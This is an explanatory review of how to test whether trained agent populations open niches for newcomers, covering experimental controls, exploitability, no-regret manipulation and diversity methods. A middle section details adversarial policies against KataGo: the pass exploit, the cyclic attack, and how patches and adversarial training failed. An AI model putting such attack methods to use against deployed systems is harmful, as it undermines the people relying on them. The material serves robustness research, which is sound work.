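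In Allelopathy, crowding and complementary work both make eating B more rewarding relative to eating A. As A-eaters multiply on an island, they compete for the same shrubs, which lowers the return from A. Their eating also lets B spread, which raises the return from B. The difference between the two returns combines these effects, but recording each return separately would show how much each effect contributes.

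On the farm, one route leads to another. Watering and weeding make a lasting improvement to the crop, which attracts agents that only harvest, and these then crowd the agents that do the work. The beach combines both routes from the start, because each agent that dies inland moves biomass from the sea to the land, making the sea poorer by as much as the land becomes richer. Most populations without a compass died out at this stage because the sea could no longer feed them and they had no reliable way back from the land.

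## Showing that other learners caused the opening

If an entrant joins a trained population and gets more reward from some behaviour p than it would have from the reference policy, the residents' learning may have opened that niche. But p might have been just as rewarding before anyone learned, the environment might have drifted in a way that favoured p, or the entrant might have trained for longer than the agents in the comparison. Any of these would also make the gain G(p) positive, so the experimenter has to change one condition at a time and measure G(p) again.

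The reference policy has to stay the same throughout. The experimenter can either test one fixed policy p in all the conditions or train a new entrant in each. Using a fixed policy isolates the value of one behaviour. New entrants are useful for searching because they can find behaviours that nobody thought of, but their results also depend on how easy it is to learn in each condition.

### Freezing the residents, then replacing them

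The experimenter freezes the residents by no longer updating their networks, while letting them continue to act. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* to study how skills accumulate over generations. Each new agent learned in an environment with a frozen agent from the previous generation, so it faced an ordinary single-agent problem.

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt during an episode if its network has memory. In one of Cook and colleagues' two set-ups, all the learning that passed between generations happened this way, and they restored the older agent's memory to a saved state before each trial. A test with frozen residents needs to restore the residents' memory in the same way.

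If the entrant still gains when the residents' policies are frozen, the gain doesn't depend on the residents continuing to adapt. It may not depend on their earlier learning either. Freezing can also overstate the gain, because residents that kept learning might find a way to counter the entrant.

The next step is to replace the residents with the same number of untrained agents, with the same bodies and starting positions. If p still pays as much, the residents' learning wasn't necessary. The niche could then come from the environment or from the mere presence of other bodies, and a run with no residents at all would separate those two. (The fixed-population runs in Malthusian reinforcement learning similarly separated crowding from changes in population size.)

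Hamon and colleagues made both comparisons on their simulated farm. Only trained agents raised the crop above its level in an empty world, which is good evidence that learned behaviour caused the increase. But they measured the amount of crop. To support a claim about the niche for cheaters, they would need to make the same comparisons using the reward of an agent that only harvests.

Untrained agents are a crude substitute, because a random network may jitter on the spot or block a doorway. A copy of the residents saved early in training is a useful extra comparison. In hide-and-seek, for example, one could test ramp use against hiders that already run away but don't yet build.

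### Resetting or keeping their changes

Trained residents may have changed the environment as well as their own behaviour. To separate these effects, the experimenter runs the test twice with the same frozen residents, once in the environment as they left it and once in a copy restored to its starting condition.

The residents may alter the restored copy again during the test. Hiders that know how to build will put up a new shelter within the preparation phase, so a full game after a reset still includes the effects of building. The experimenter has to either end the test before the residents can rebuild or block those changes without affecting the rest of their behaviour.

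An environment can also change independently of the residents, as when plants spread, seasons change, or designers alter the settings during training. The control is to run the environment for the same length of time without the residents and then test the entrant there. This control is also needed because an entrant could learn better in a changing world for reasons unrelated to the other learners. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that making an environment's own dynamics more random can improve learning in a world without resets, even for a single agent.

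For example, in the farm runs where wild food became scarce partway through training, the designers had made farming more attractive, so the agents' switch to farming is not evidence that other learners opened a niche.

### Swapping the order of entry

An entrant might succeed because it is a better learner than the residents. To check this, the experimenter trains learner A first and introduces B, then trains B first and introduces A, then starts both together. If B gains in every order, its advantage probably comes from its algorithm or network. If each learner gains only when it arrives second, the more likely cause is the residents' earlier adaptation.

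Order can matter greatly even between identical learners. *Competing Bandits* (2020) simulates a market in which two algorithms compete for customers. Each faces a multi-armed bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. An algorithm learns only from the customers who choose it, and each customer chooses the algorithm with the higher average reward over its last 100 customers.

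When two copies of the same algorithm start together, each gets half the market on average. In one set of simulations, the first copy had a head start of 200 rounds before 2,000 rounds of competition. The late copy got 0.3% of the market when both used Thompson sampling, which explores efficiently, and 30% when both used a greedy algorithm, which never deliberately explores. Every condition reused the same pre-drawn tables of rewards, so luckier draws in one condition can't explain the difference.

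In this market, the resident's head start mostly closed an opening. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) tests two reasons for this separately. In one experiment, the early algorithm kept its data but lost its reputational lead. In another, it kept its reputation but lost the data it had gathered alone. With either advantage, it did substantially better than when it competed from the start. The data are similar to what a resident has learned, and the reputation is similar to a lasting change it has made to its surroundings.

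### Matching the training budget

An entrant that has trained for an extra million steps may do better just because of the extra training. Researchers usually control for this by equalising total experience. Cook and colleagues compared the last of G generations, each trained for T steps, with a single agent trained for G × T steps. They averaged all their results over 10 seeds (independent runs with different random starting values).

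In Cook and colleagues' simplest task, agents had to learn a hidden sequence of digits. When agents learned by updating the network's weights, one round of passing skills on beat a single agent trained for the length of five generations. But the researchers concluded that the long-trained agent had settled too early on a mediocre policy, and it improved when they periodically reset its last two layers. Part of the generations' apparent advantage therefore came from a weakness in the control.

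This weakness is called the primacy bias, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In one experiment, excessive training on an agent's earliest interactions could ruin the rest of its learning. In another, an affected agent collected data that were good enough to learn from, but it couldn't make use of them.

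Equal budgets are necessary but can still produce an unfair comparison. A safer design gives entrants the same number of steps and network updates in every condition and measures their gain at several points during training. If the gain is larger among trained residents at every point, extra training is a poor explanation. It also helps to compare the entrant with a resident that keeps learning for the same length of time, which shows how much an existing agent gains from the additional steps.

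### A two-by-two design

Two of these controls can be combined to give four conditions, with the residents either trained or untrained and their changes to the environment either kept or reset. The gains below are invented for illustration.

| Invented gains for one entrant policy | Changes reset | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained residents | 4 | 8 |
| Trained residents | 6 | 10 |

For the top right cell, the experimenter saves the environment that the trained residents have altered and puts untrained agents into it. All four cells use the same entrant policy, reference policy and test length.

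With untrained residents and a fresh environment, the entrant already gains 4. Trained residents raise the gain to 6, so their current behaviour accounts for 2. Keeping their changes to the environment raises it to 10, so those lasting changes account for 4 more. Because the top left cell is already positive, the residents enlarged an existing niche by 6 and did not create an emergent one.

The division into 2 and 4 is this tidy only because the top right cell is 8, which means that the changes add 4 whoever the residents are. Suppose it were 5 instead. The changes alone would then add 1 and the behaviour alone would add 2, but both together would still add 6. The missing 3 is the interaction:

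(trained, kept) − (trained, reset) − (untrained, kept) + (untrained, reset) = 10 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 3

An interaction like this would arise if irrigated land were worth much more to an entrant while the residents went on tending it. The shares would also depend on the order of the steps. Starting with behaviour gives 2 for behaviour and 4 for the changes, whereas starting with the changes gives 1 for the changes and 5 for behaviour. Publishing all four cells avoids choosing an arbitrary order.

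Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ran into the same difficulty with a smaller question. They wanted to know how changing one action in a recorded episode would have altered the outcome, partly through the later actions of all the agents and partly through the state of the environment. In their experiments, the two effects, each measured from the original episode, did not always add up to the total. They proved that another formula always holds:

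total effect = effect through the agents − effect of undoing the change in state while the agents still respond to it

In the invented table, undoing the environmental changes reduces the gain from 10 to 6. This is an effect of −4, and 2 − (−4) = 6. In their simulated hospital, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis. Overriding one of the assistant's recommendations would have raised the chance of success from 0 to 0.82. Later decisions accounted for 0.374 of that increase and the patient's condition for 0.446. Their method requires assumptions about the hidden randomness in a past episode. An experimenter with a simulator can avoid most of these assumptions by running the four cells directly.

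### Why the run is the unit

A whole run, from random initial networks to the final test, counts as one independent test of whether a niche opens, even if its population has 100 agents. The agents share one environment and have adapted to one another, so an early accident can affect them all.

A standard formula for clustered data shows how much this matters. With k runs, m agents per run and a correlation ρ between agents in the same run, the effective number of observations is

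k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Five runs of 100 agents with a within-run correlation of ρ = 0.5 provide about as much information as 10 independent observations, and this number falls toward 5 as ρ approaches 1. Testing a thousand entrants against one trained population measures that population precisely but provides very little information about populations from other training runs.

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes an evolutionary simulation without rewards or reinforcement learning. Agents that keep their energy up for long enough produce offspring with slightly altered neural networks, and starving agents die. Food grows back mainly next to existing food, so overeating can strip an area bare. The world is never reset during the simulation's million time steps, so each generation lives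 with whatever its predecessors left.

Three of the five seeds ended in collapse. In one of the two surviving runs, food was plentiful at first and most agents travelled widely. After about 200,000 steps, food had become scarcer, and a second type of agent spread, which stayed beside a patch and let it regrow before eating. The two types then coexisted. In the other surviving run, the agents had destroyed nearly all the patches, travellers dominated, and agents that stayed put appeared only occasionally. Hamon and colleagues suggest that the state of the food explains the difference. If so, waiting beside a patch would be a niche that depends on earlier agents having left patches intact.

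Hamon and colleagues also moved evolved agents from the first run into small test worlds. Of 50 agents tested alone, 9 ate more greedily when food was scarce than when it was abundant. When the agents could reproduce and gained neighbours, average consumption rose. These tests show how the agents react to food and company, but all 50 came from one run, so the tests can't show how often evolution produces such agents. A more direct test of the proposed niche would move the patient foragers into the other run's stripped world and the travellers into the foragers' world. The researchers argue that resets would have prevented the feedback between population and food, but they report no matching runs with resets.

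The number of seeds needed, with one per run, depends on how often the niche opens. If it opens in a fraction q of runs, the chance that it opens in none of n runs is (1 − q)^n. A niche that opens in one run in five will not appear in any of five runs about a third of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If a niche opens in none of 10 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% limit).

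Estimating the interaction in the two-by-two design takes more seeds than a simple comparison. The interaction combines four measurements instead of two, so if the cells are independent and equally noisy, it takes twice as many runs per cell to reach the same standard error. Using copies of the same trained population in several cells can reduce the noise, and the analysis then treats each population's set of results as one observation.

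### A sham control

Altering an environment usually uses energy or some other resource, so a comparison between agents that can alter it and agents that can't mixes the effect of the alteration with the effect of using that resource. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) separates the two effects with a sham control in another evolutionary simulation. The simulation's 512 agents live on a 128 × 128 grid of reacting chemicals, and each can move, secrete a further chemical, or do nothing. Each agent's genome is a variable-length string of instructions from a fixed alphabet. The simulation automatically rejects offspring whose genomes need too much energy to maintain.

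In an earlier experiment, the complexity of the population's behaviour had stopped rising. Sharma predicted that niche construction would raise it above this level within 50,000 generations. In the real condition, agents used 0.05 units of energy to secrete the chemical. In the sham condition, they ran the same secretion code and used the same amount of energy, but the program left the chemical field unchanged. She did 10 runs of each condition, each lasting 50,000 generations.

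The manipulation worked, with an average chemical level of 0.4776 in the real runs and zero in the sham runs, but complexity did not grow in either condition. A separate measure of the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both.

The result counts against the prediction that secretion would raise complexity in this system. It doesn't settle whether niche construction opens niches, because Sharma measured complexity and never tested whether an entrant could gain. Because the alphabet of instructions was fixed, the chemical may have created an opening that no available string could exploit, or no opening at all.

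The secreted chemical may also have had no way to affect the agents. In the published description, the agents sense two other chemicals and their own energy, and the equations for those two chemicals contain no term for the secreted one. Unless the program has a link that the description leaves out, one would expect identical results. By the biologists' criteria for niche construction, the agents clearly modified their environment, but there is no evidence that this change influenced selection.

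Sharma later replaced the fixed alphabet with a genome that encodes a growing neural network, and added a mechanism that protects new designs from early competition. In preliminary tests with four seeds and 5,000 generations, genome complexity and the number of species began to differ between real and sham runs. That suggests the old genome may have been part of the problem, but she changed two things at once and the sample is small. A positive control would help interpret null results. In such a control, the experimenter makes a change by hand that is known to favour a new behaviour, then checks that the population can find that behaviour.

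### Several niches and two kinds of selection

A result from one environment may not carry over to another. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, studied this in a more abstract evolutionary model. Each agent has four genes, which set its preferred environmental state, how far it tolerates other states, its mutation rate, and how much it raises or lowers the state of a niche when it reproduces there. A higher state lets a niche support more agents. The agents' accumulated effect b on a niche in generation g is

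b(g) = γ · b(g − 1) + Σ a_k

where a_k is the change made by agent k and γ is the share of earlier changes that persists. With their value of γ = 0.5, a constant contribution builds up to twice its size, and half the remaining effect disappears in each generation after the agents leave.

Under global selection, where agents compete across the whole environment on their average fitness, the population died out in 10 of 10 runs with one niche, 4 of 10 with 20 niches, 3 of 10 with 50, and 2 of 10 with 100. Agents with several niches could leave one and let it recover, but with a single niche the changes accumulated in the only place available. Ten runs per condition are enough to distinguish one niche from 20 (p ≈ 0.01 by Fisher's exact test), but the difference between 20 and 100 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.63).

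Nisioti and Moulin-Frier also ran populations with the construction gene held at zero, using 100 niches. Under global selection, construction led to agents that tolerated a wider range of conditions. In 9 of 10 runs, the population also moved to one edge of the environment, while populations without construction stayed near the centre. Under local selection, where agents compete separately within each niche, construction led to higher mutation rates and more genetic diversity. Agents raised the state of some niches and lowered that of others, making the niches more different from one another.

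Forcing the gene to zero is a weaker control than resetting the environment at the end of a run. The two populations diverge from the first generation onward, so the comparison covers the whole history of construction, including its effects on the agents. It can show that construction mattered, but not how much of a later entrant's gain came from the residents' behaviour and how much from the state of the niches.

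Nisioti and Moulin-Frier called for tests with reinforcement learners in worlds where agents forage or avoid predators. The 2026 farm study, which Moulin-Frier also worked on, seems to be the closest later test. But the farm resets between episodes, so no agent inherits land that others improved earlier, and the experiments do not vary the number of niches or compare local with global selection.

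In a fuller test on the farm, the experimenter could let the soil and seeds persist between episodes, run all four conditions of the two-by-two design, and measure the gain of an entrant that only harvests. A sham condition could make residents spend the usual time and effort on watering while the ground stayed dry. The experimenter would have to freeze the residents' policies for that condition, because agents that were still learning would probably stop watering once it no longer increased their reward.

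## Searching for an unfilled niche by training an entrant

The tests in the previous section need a candidate behaviour. If none is known, the experimenter can freeze the residents, train a new agent against them, and compare its return with the reference policy's over fresh episodes. If this entrant has the higher return, it has found a niche, and the two-by-two design can then show whether the residents' learning created it.

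### Exploitability and its lower bound

Exploitability measures the largest opening that a resident policy leaves. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy π is

expl(π) = max_p u(p, π) − v

Here u(p, π) is what policy p earns on average against π, and v is the value of the game, the most that a player can guarantee itself against any opponent. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and a copy of the resident would also earn 0, so exploitability is the largest possible gain G when the reference policy is "copy the resident". In other games, exploitability covers what each player could gain if it alone changed strategy. *ApproxED* (2023), a study of methods for finding equilibria, uses the term this way.

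Suppose a resident plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The three simplest replies earn, per round:

- always paper: 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25
- always rock: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- always scissors: 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25

Mixing these replies can't beat the best of them, so the resident's exploitability is 0.25. Suppose an entrant stops training early and plays paper 40% of the time and rock 60%. It earns 0.10 a round, which proves that an opening exists, but the opening is two and a half times that large. A trained entrant's return is only a lower bound on exploitability, because some other policy might have earned more.

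Even the average score of 0.10 is an estimate. Each round scores 1, 0 or −1, and it takes about 230 rounds for a 95% interval around that average to exclude zero. If the experimenter trains several entrants and picks the best, the final comparison needs new games, because luck probably raised the winner's score a little in the first set.

One can find an exact best response in rock-paper-scissors by checking every reply, but this is impossible in a large game because it requires going through the whole tree of possible games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trained a best response with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, the resulting estimate converged to the true exploitability. In large games, the trained response exploited strong agents, including one built on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, but there was no exact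 figure to compare the estimate with.

Measuring exploitability also involves putting the entrant in an existing player's place. To find an opening for an additional agent, like the third forager in the two-patch example, the experimenter has to add the entrant without removing a resident.

The entrant should also maximise its own return. In a zero-sum game, this is equivalent to minimising the residents' return, but in other games an adversary can reduce their return by lowering everyone's, including its own. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a coin-collecting game in which such an adversary collected no coins and every resident scored zero, regardless of how it was trained. Those scores don't show whether there is an unfilled niche. The paper's own attacks, which require the adversary to stay rational, exposed weaknesses in fixed policies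 without this self-sabotage.

### The openings in KataGo

The best-known search of this kind is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which trained entrants against a resident, KataGo, that was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It can also search possible continuations before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

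The entrant began with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo. Because an untrained entrant would lose almost every game to a strong version, it started against early ones and moved to a stronger version, or one that searched more, each time its win rate passed a threshold. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output to predict KataGo's reply.

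The first entrant won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, then ending the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing could still change the result. The first entrant lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a second one, which learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good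 consumer hardware. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

Both entrants lose to human amateurs, so their wins over KataGo come from a particular weakness in it, not from greater overall skill. The entrants beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the entrants, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

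The strategy that beat the latest KataGo worked poorly against a much earlier version. That suggests later training produced the weakness, as expected of an emergent niche, though the earlier version had already had substantial training. Filling the niche was easier than finding it. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

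### Defences that moved the opening

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original entrant won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But after another 1,154.9 GPU-days of training against the hardened program, the entrant won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

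In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness. The table includes two results from Wang and colleagues for comparison.

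| Resident | Resident's visits per move | Attack | Entrant's win rate | Entrant's training compute as a share of the resident's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | Cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
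| Final defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, by the ninth attacker | 42% | 26% |
| Final defender after nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, by a new entrant | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues gave 14% for the first attack, but the 10% uses a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The last percentage is so large because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, whereas its attacker built on an existing attacker.

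In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a board position. The other attacks are variants of the cyclic one that a human would hardly tell apart. An amateur can defend against all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. KataGo learned to handle the examples it saw but didn't learn the general idea.

With a little search, each defender in the nine rounds usually beat every earlier attacker, so closing a known weakness took fairly little compute. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. The final defender was somewhat weaker at ordinary play, though, losing 66% of its games to the June 2022 KataGo at equal search.

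The transformer result makes the original network type an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, and none of them exploits it. If they are right, more self-play could make a resident stronger on average without closing the opening. The experiments cover only one game and don't test this explanation directly, but they do show that a high win rate against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that a resident leaves no openings.

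### Reporting a search that finds nothing

Three of the nine attackers did rather badly against the defenders they had trained on. The ninth attacker beat those same defenders, even when they searched heavily, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three weak attackers had got stuck during training. Seen alone, each failure would have looked like a successful defence.

The risk of stopping too early is even clearer with the final defender. A new entrant levelled off after 1,401 GPU-days with a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker, which had used 7,337 GPU-days including its predecessors' training, won 59% against the same defender at the same level of search. A researcher who stopped when the new entrant levelled off might have wrongly concluded that the opening was nearly closed.

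A report of a failed search should therefore state how much training compute the search used. Tseng and colleagues define a resident policy's training-compute robustness at level p as the least compute that can train an entrant to win at least a fraction 1 − p of games against it, using no more compute per move than the resident. An experiment can only put an upper bound on this minimum, because a better training method may need less. The compute that trained the resident is always an upper bound at the 50% level, since a copy of the resident would win half its games.

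More compute doesn't help an entrant that keeps returning to the same mediocre strategy, so it also helps to restart training, preferably from different starting points. The gift attack came from a run that started from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic strategy. Two later runs started from more developed cyclic attackers and found further cyclic attacks.

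The entrant's knowledge of the residents can change the result as much as its training. The first KataGo entrant won 88% of games against an opponent with 8 visits when it could fully simulate the opponent's search, but only 15% when it could only sample moves from the opponent's network. A designer who wants to find every harmful opening should give the entrant as much information as possible. A designer who wants to know whether real newcomers will find one should give the entrant only the information those newcomers would have.

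Finally, a failed search needs a positive control. Timbers and colleagues had one in their small games, where they could calculate the right answer. A useful report of a failure, with invented numbers, might read: "We trained five entrants from three starting points, each for 1,000 GPU-days with full access to the residents' network. The best gained 0.02 over the reference policy. Against residents with a deliberate weakness worth 0.25, four of five entrants gained at least 0.20." This supports a much narrower claim than "the residents have no openings", but others can check it and improve on it.

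A search that takes less compute can also suggest where to look for a niche. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which collects situations where a given policy does badly. It finds them with a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps the best example of each of many different kinds, rather than by training an opponent. These situations would count as a niche only if an entrant could bring them about.

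### Finding several niches

An entrant that follows its rewards tends to settle in the nearest niche. Wang and colleagues found the second weakness in KataGo by patching the first and searching again, but this method requires someone to understand each weakness and know how to fix it. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) automates a similar process using competitive exclusion, in which a niche becomes less attractive to other parts of the learner once one part has occupied it.

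Everything happens inside one agent. Its network has several output branches, or heads, and each head is a sub-policy with its own estimate Q of the return from each action. In every episode, a randomly chosen head i controls the agent. That head learns from the actual rewards. All the other heads learn from the same observations and actions, but with every reward replaced by 0. The loss that training reduces is

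L = (Q_i − R)² + (Σ_{j≠i} Q_j)²

where R is the return that head i is learning to predict. The first term corrects the acting head's estimate, and the second pushes down the other heads' values for the states it visited.

In the example of the two food patches, a lone forager gets 12 on patch A and 5 on patch B, so an ordinary learner should always choose A. Suppose the forager has two heads, its observations don't reveal which head is acting, and head 1 makes three quarters of the visits to A. The average loss is then smallest when each head's value for A is 12 times its share of the visits, which is 9 for head 1 and 3 for head 2. If only head 2 visits B, its value for B is the full 5, so it chooses B as if A were crowded, even though the forager is alone.

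Sunehag and colleagues derive the loss from value decomposition, a method for training teams that share a reward. They wrongly state that, by the triangle inequality, their loss is never smaller than the standard one, (Σ_k Q_k − R)². With a = Q_i − R and b = Σ_{j≠i} Q_j, their loss is a² + b², while the standard loss is (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, which is larger whenever a and b have the same sign. If both are 1, their loss is 2 and the standard loss is 4. The paper assumes non-negative rewards, so b should usually be positive, and the claim then fails whenever the acting head overestimates its return. Their loss is always at least half the standard one, so reducing it to zero would still reduce the standard loss to zero. The experimental results don't depend on the error.

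In the first experiment, an agent with nine heads could eat one mushroom per episode in a maze. Green mushrooms gave a reward of 0.75 per step for 25 steps, blue gave 1.0, and red, in a distant corner, gave 1.25. In a comparison agent without the second loss term, all nine heads settled on blue. With the term, two heads stayed on green, two on blue and five found red.

In a second task, the agent could carry molecules. Carrying a red one earned more reward than carrying a green one, but bringing two greens together earned the most. All the comparison agent's heads stayed with red. With DTE, two heads found the green pair early, and eventually all nine used it. Sunehag and colleagues explain that as heads learn to recognise from the state which of them is acting, they stop excluding one another and can share the best niche. This helps if the aim is one good policy, but an experimenter who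 wants a list of niches should save the heads during training, because the final ones may all do the same thing.

The hardest task required the agent to keep two cycles of chemical reactions running, but holding a "distractor" molecule gave a small, easy reward. One head received five times as many training episodes as each of the others, and it learned to run the cycles. A standard agent with a single head never learned to do more than hold the distractor. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss term, because the standard agent also lacked the other heads and the uneven training.

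None of these environments contained other agents. One could train a DTE agent against frozen residents, but only with rewards that are never negative. In hide-and-seek, for example, the designer would have to shift the usual rewards of +1 and −1.

### When the learning rule is the opening

A search that freezes the residents can't find a niche that depends on them continuing to learn. For example, an entrant that can predict how a resident updates its policy can take actions that earn low rewards now to change what the resident does later.

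*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studied this in two-player games repeated for T rounds. A learner's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given what its opponent did. A no-regret learner's expected regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Many common no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, which means they almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. One example is multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its past payoffs accumulate.

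The natural reference policy for the entrant is the fixed mixture of actions that earns it the most when the learner responds as well as it can. Its return is called the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues give a small game in which an entrant can earn much more than this. In this version, each cell gives the entrant's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
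| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The entrant profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if the entrant plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays whichever action would have earned most so far, a simplified form of mean-based learning. The entrant plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, whose total rises to 50, while the total for Middle falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. Then the entrant switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after about 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total rises by only 1 per round, so it needs all 500 remaining rounds to make up its deficit. The entrant collects 2 per round for about 450 rounds, which averages about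 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The learner ends with a total of about 0, as would any learner that had played only Middle or only Right, so its regret is almost zero even though the entrant exploited it for nearly half the game. Freezing the learner halfway through would hide this opening, because the learner would keep playing Left and the entrant would get 0 from either action. To find such an opening, the experimenter has to let the resident keep learning, and should have each of the entrant's training episodes cover the resident's whole learning history from the same starting point.

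Deng and colleagues proved when an entrant can and can't gain this way. In the table, a "lasting" gain is a fixed amount above the Stackelberg value in every round, however long the game lasts.

| Learner | Game | Can the entrant make a lasting gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | Constant-sum | No |
| Any no-regret learner with two actions | Any two-player game | No |
| No-swap-regret learner | Any two-player game | No |
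| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | Some games that are not constant-sum | Yes |

Swap regret is a stricter test of the learner. It measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action with the best alternative for the rounds in which it played that action. In the example, the learner played Right for about 450 rounds while the entrant played Bottom. Playing Middle would have earned the learner 1 in each of those rounds, so its swap regret is about 450. A no-swap-regret learner must keep swap regret small relative to T, which rules out the entrant's plan.

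*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that having no swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for a no-regret algorithm to be safe from manipulation by an opponent. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the entrant's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves require stronger conditions. Most environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning have several moves, and a deep network trained with PPO doesn't come with a no-regret guarantee. The theorems therefore identify a type of opening worth testing for, but they don't show how large it is in those systems.

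The entrant can still make a smaller gain in zero-sum games. If the entrant plays well, its total over T rounds lies between T · v and T · v plus the learner's regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, studied how much of that regret the entrant can gain against follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms, a family that includes multiplicative weights. With step size η, playing one fixed strategy can gain an extra amount proportional to 1/η while the learner is discovering which of its actions are bad. This gains nothing in rock-paper-scissors, because every reply to an even mixture is equally good. Alternating between strategies can gain an extra amount proportional to ηT, because the learner is always reacting to the previous move.

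A large step size reduces the first gain and increases the second, so the learner does best with η proportional to 1/√T. The total gain is then on the order of √T. Leaving constants aside, that would be 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, which an experimenter could easily miss.

A learner can be exploited even when its feedback is noisy. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who learns from imperfect records of a penalty taker's habits. It shows that a kicker who knows the goalkeeper's learning rule can still gain on the order of √T under several kinds of noise, provided the goalkeeper's average response leaves something to exploit.

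*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan against mean-based learners in general games. In zero-sum games, playing the best reply to the learner's current mixed strategy comes within the learner's regret of the best plan. A trained entrant's failure to find an opening is therefore weaker evidence that none exists in general games than in zero-sum games, because even a large opening could be computationally hard to find.

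When there are several learners, protecting each one separately may also be insufficient. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace whose owner knows how the sellers' pricing algorithms learn. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them jointly. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, even if the sellers share no random numbers. But these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the researchers prove that no efficient method can provide the same protection in general games, under a standard assumption about how hard equilibria are to compute.

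## Testing whether an entrant spreads, coexists or dies out

A training search can produce an entrant that earns more than the residents when it is the only one of its kind. If other agents adopt the same behaviour, they may compete for the same gain. The residents may also learn to counter it, as in the autocurricula that Leibo and colleagues describe. An invasion test measures these two effects separately.

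For learners, a behaviour spreads only if the training scheme copies successful policies, or if other agents' own updates move them towards it.

### The steps

1. Freeze both types and replace a few residents with entrants, say one agent in 20. The total number of agents stays the same, so that extra crowding doesn't affect the result.
2. Measure the average return of each type over the same episodes.
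3. Repeat with larger shares of entrants, such as 25%, 50% and 75%.
4. Run the reverse invasion, with a few residents among a population of entrants.
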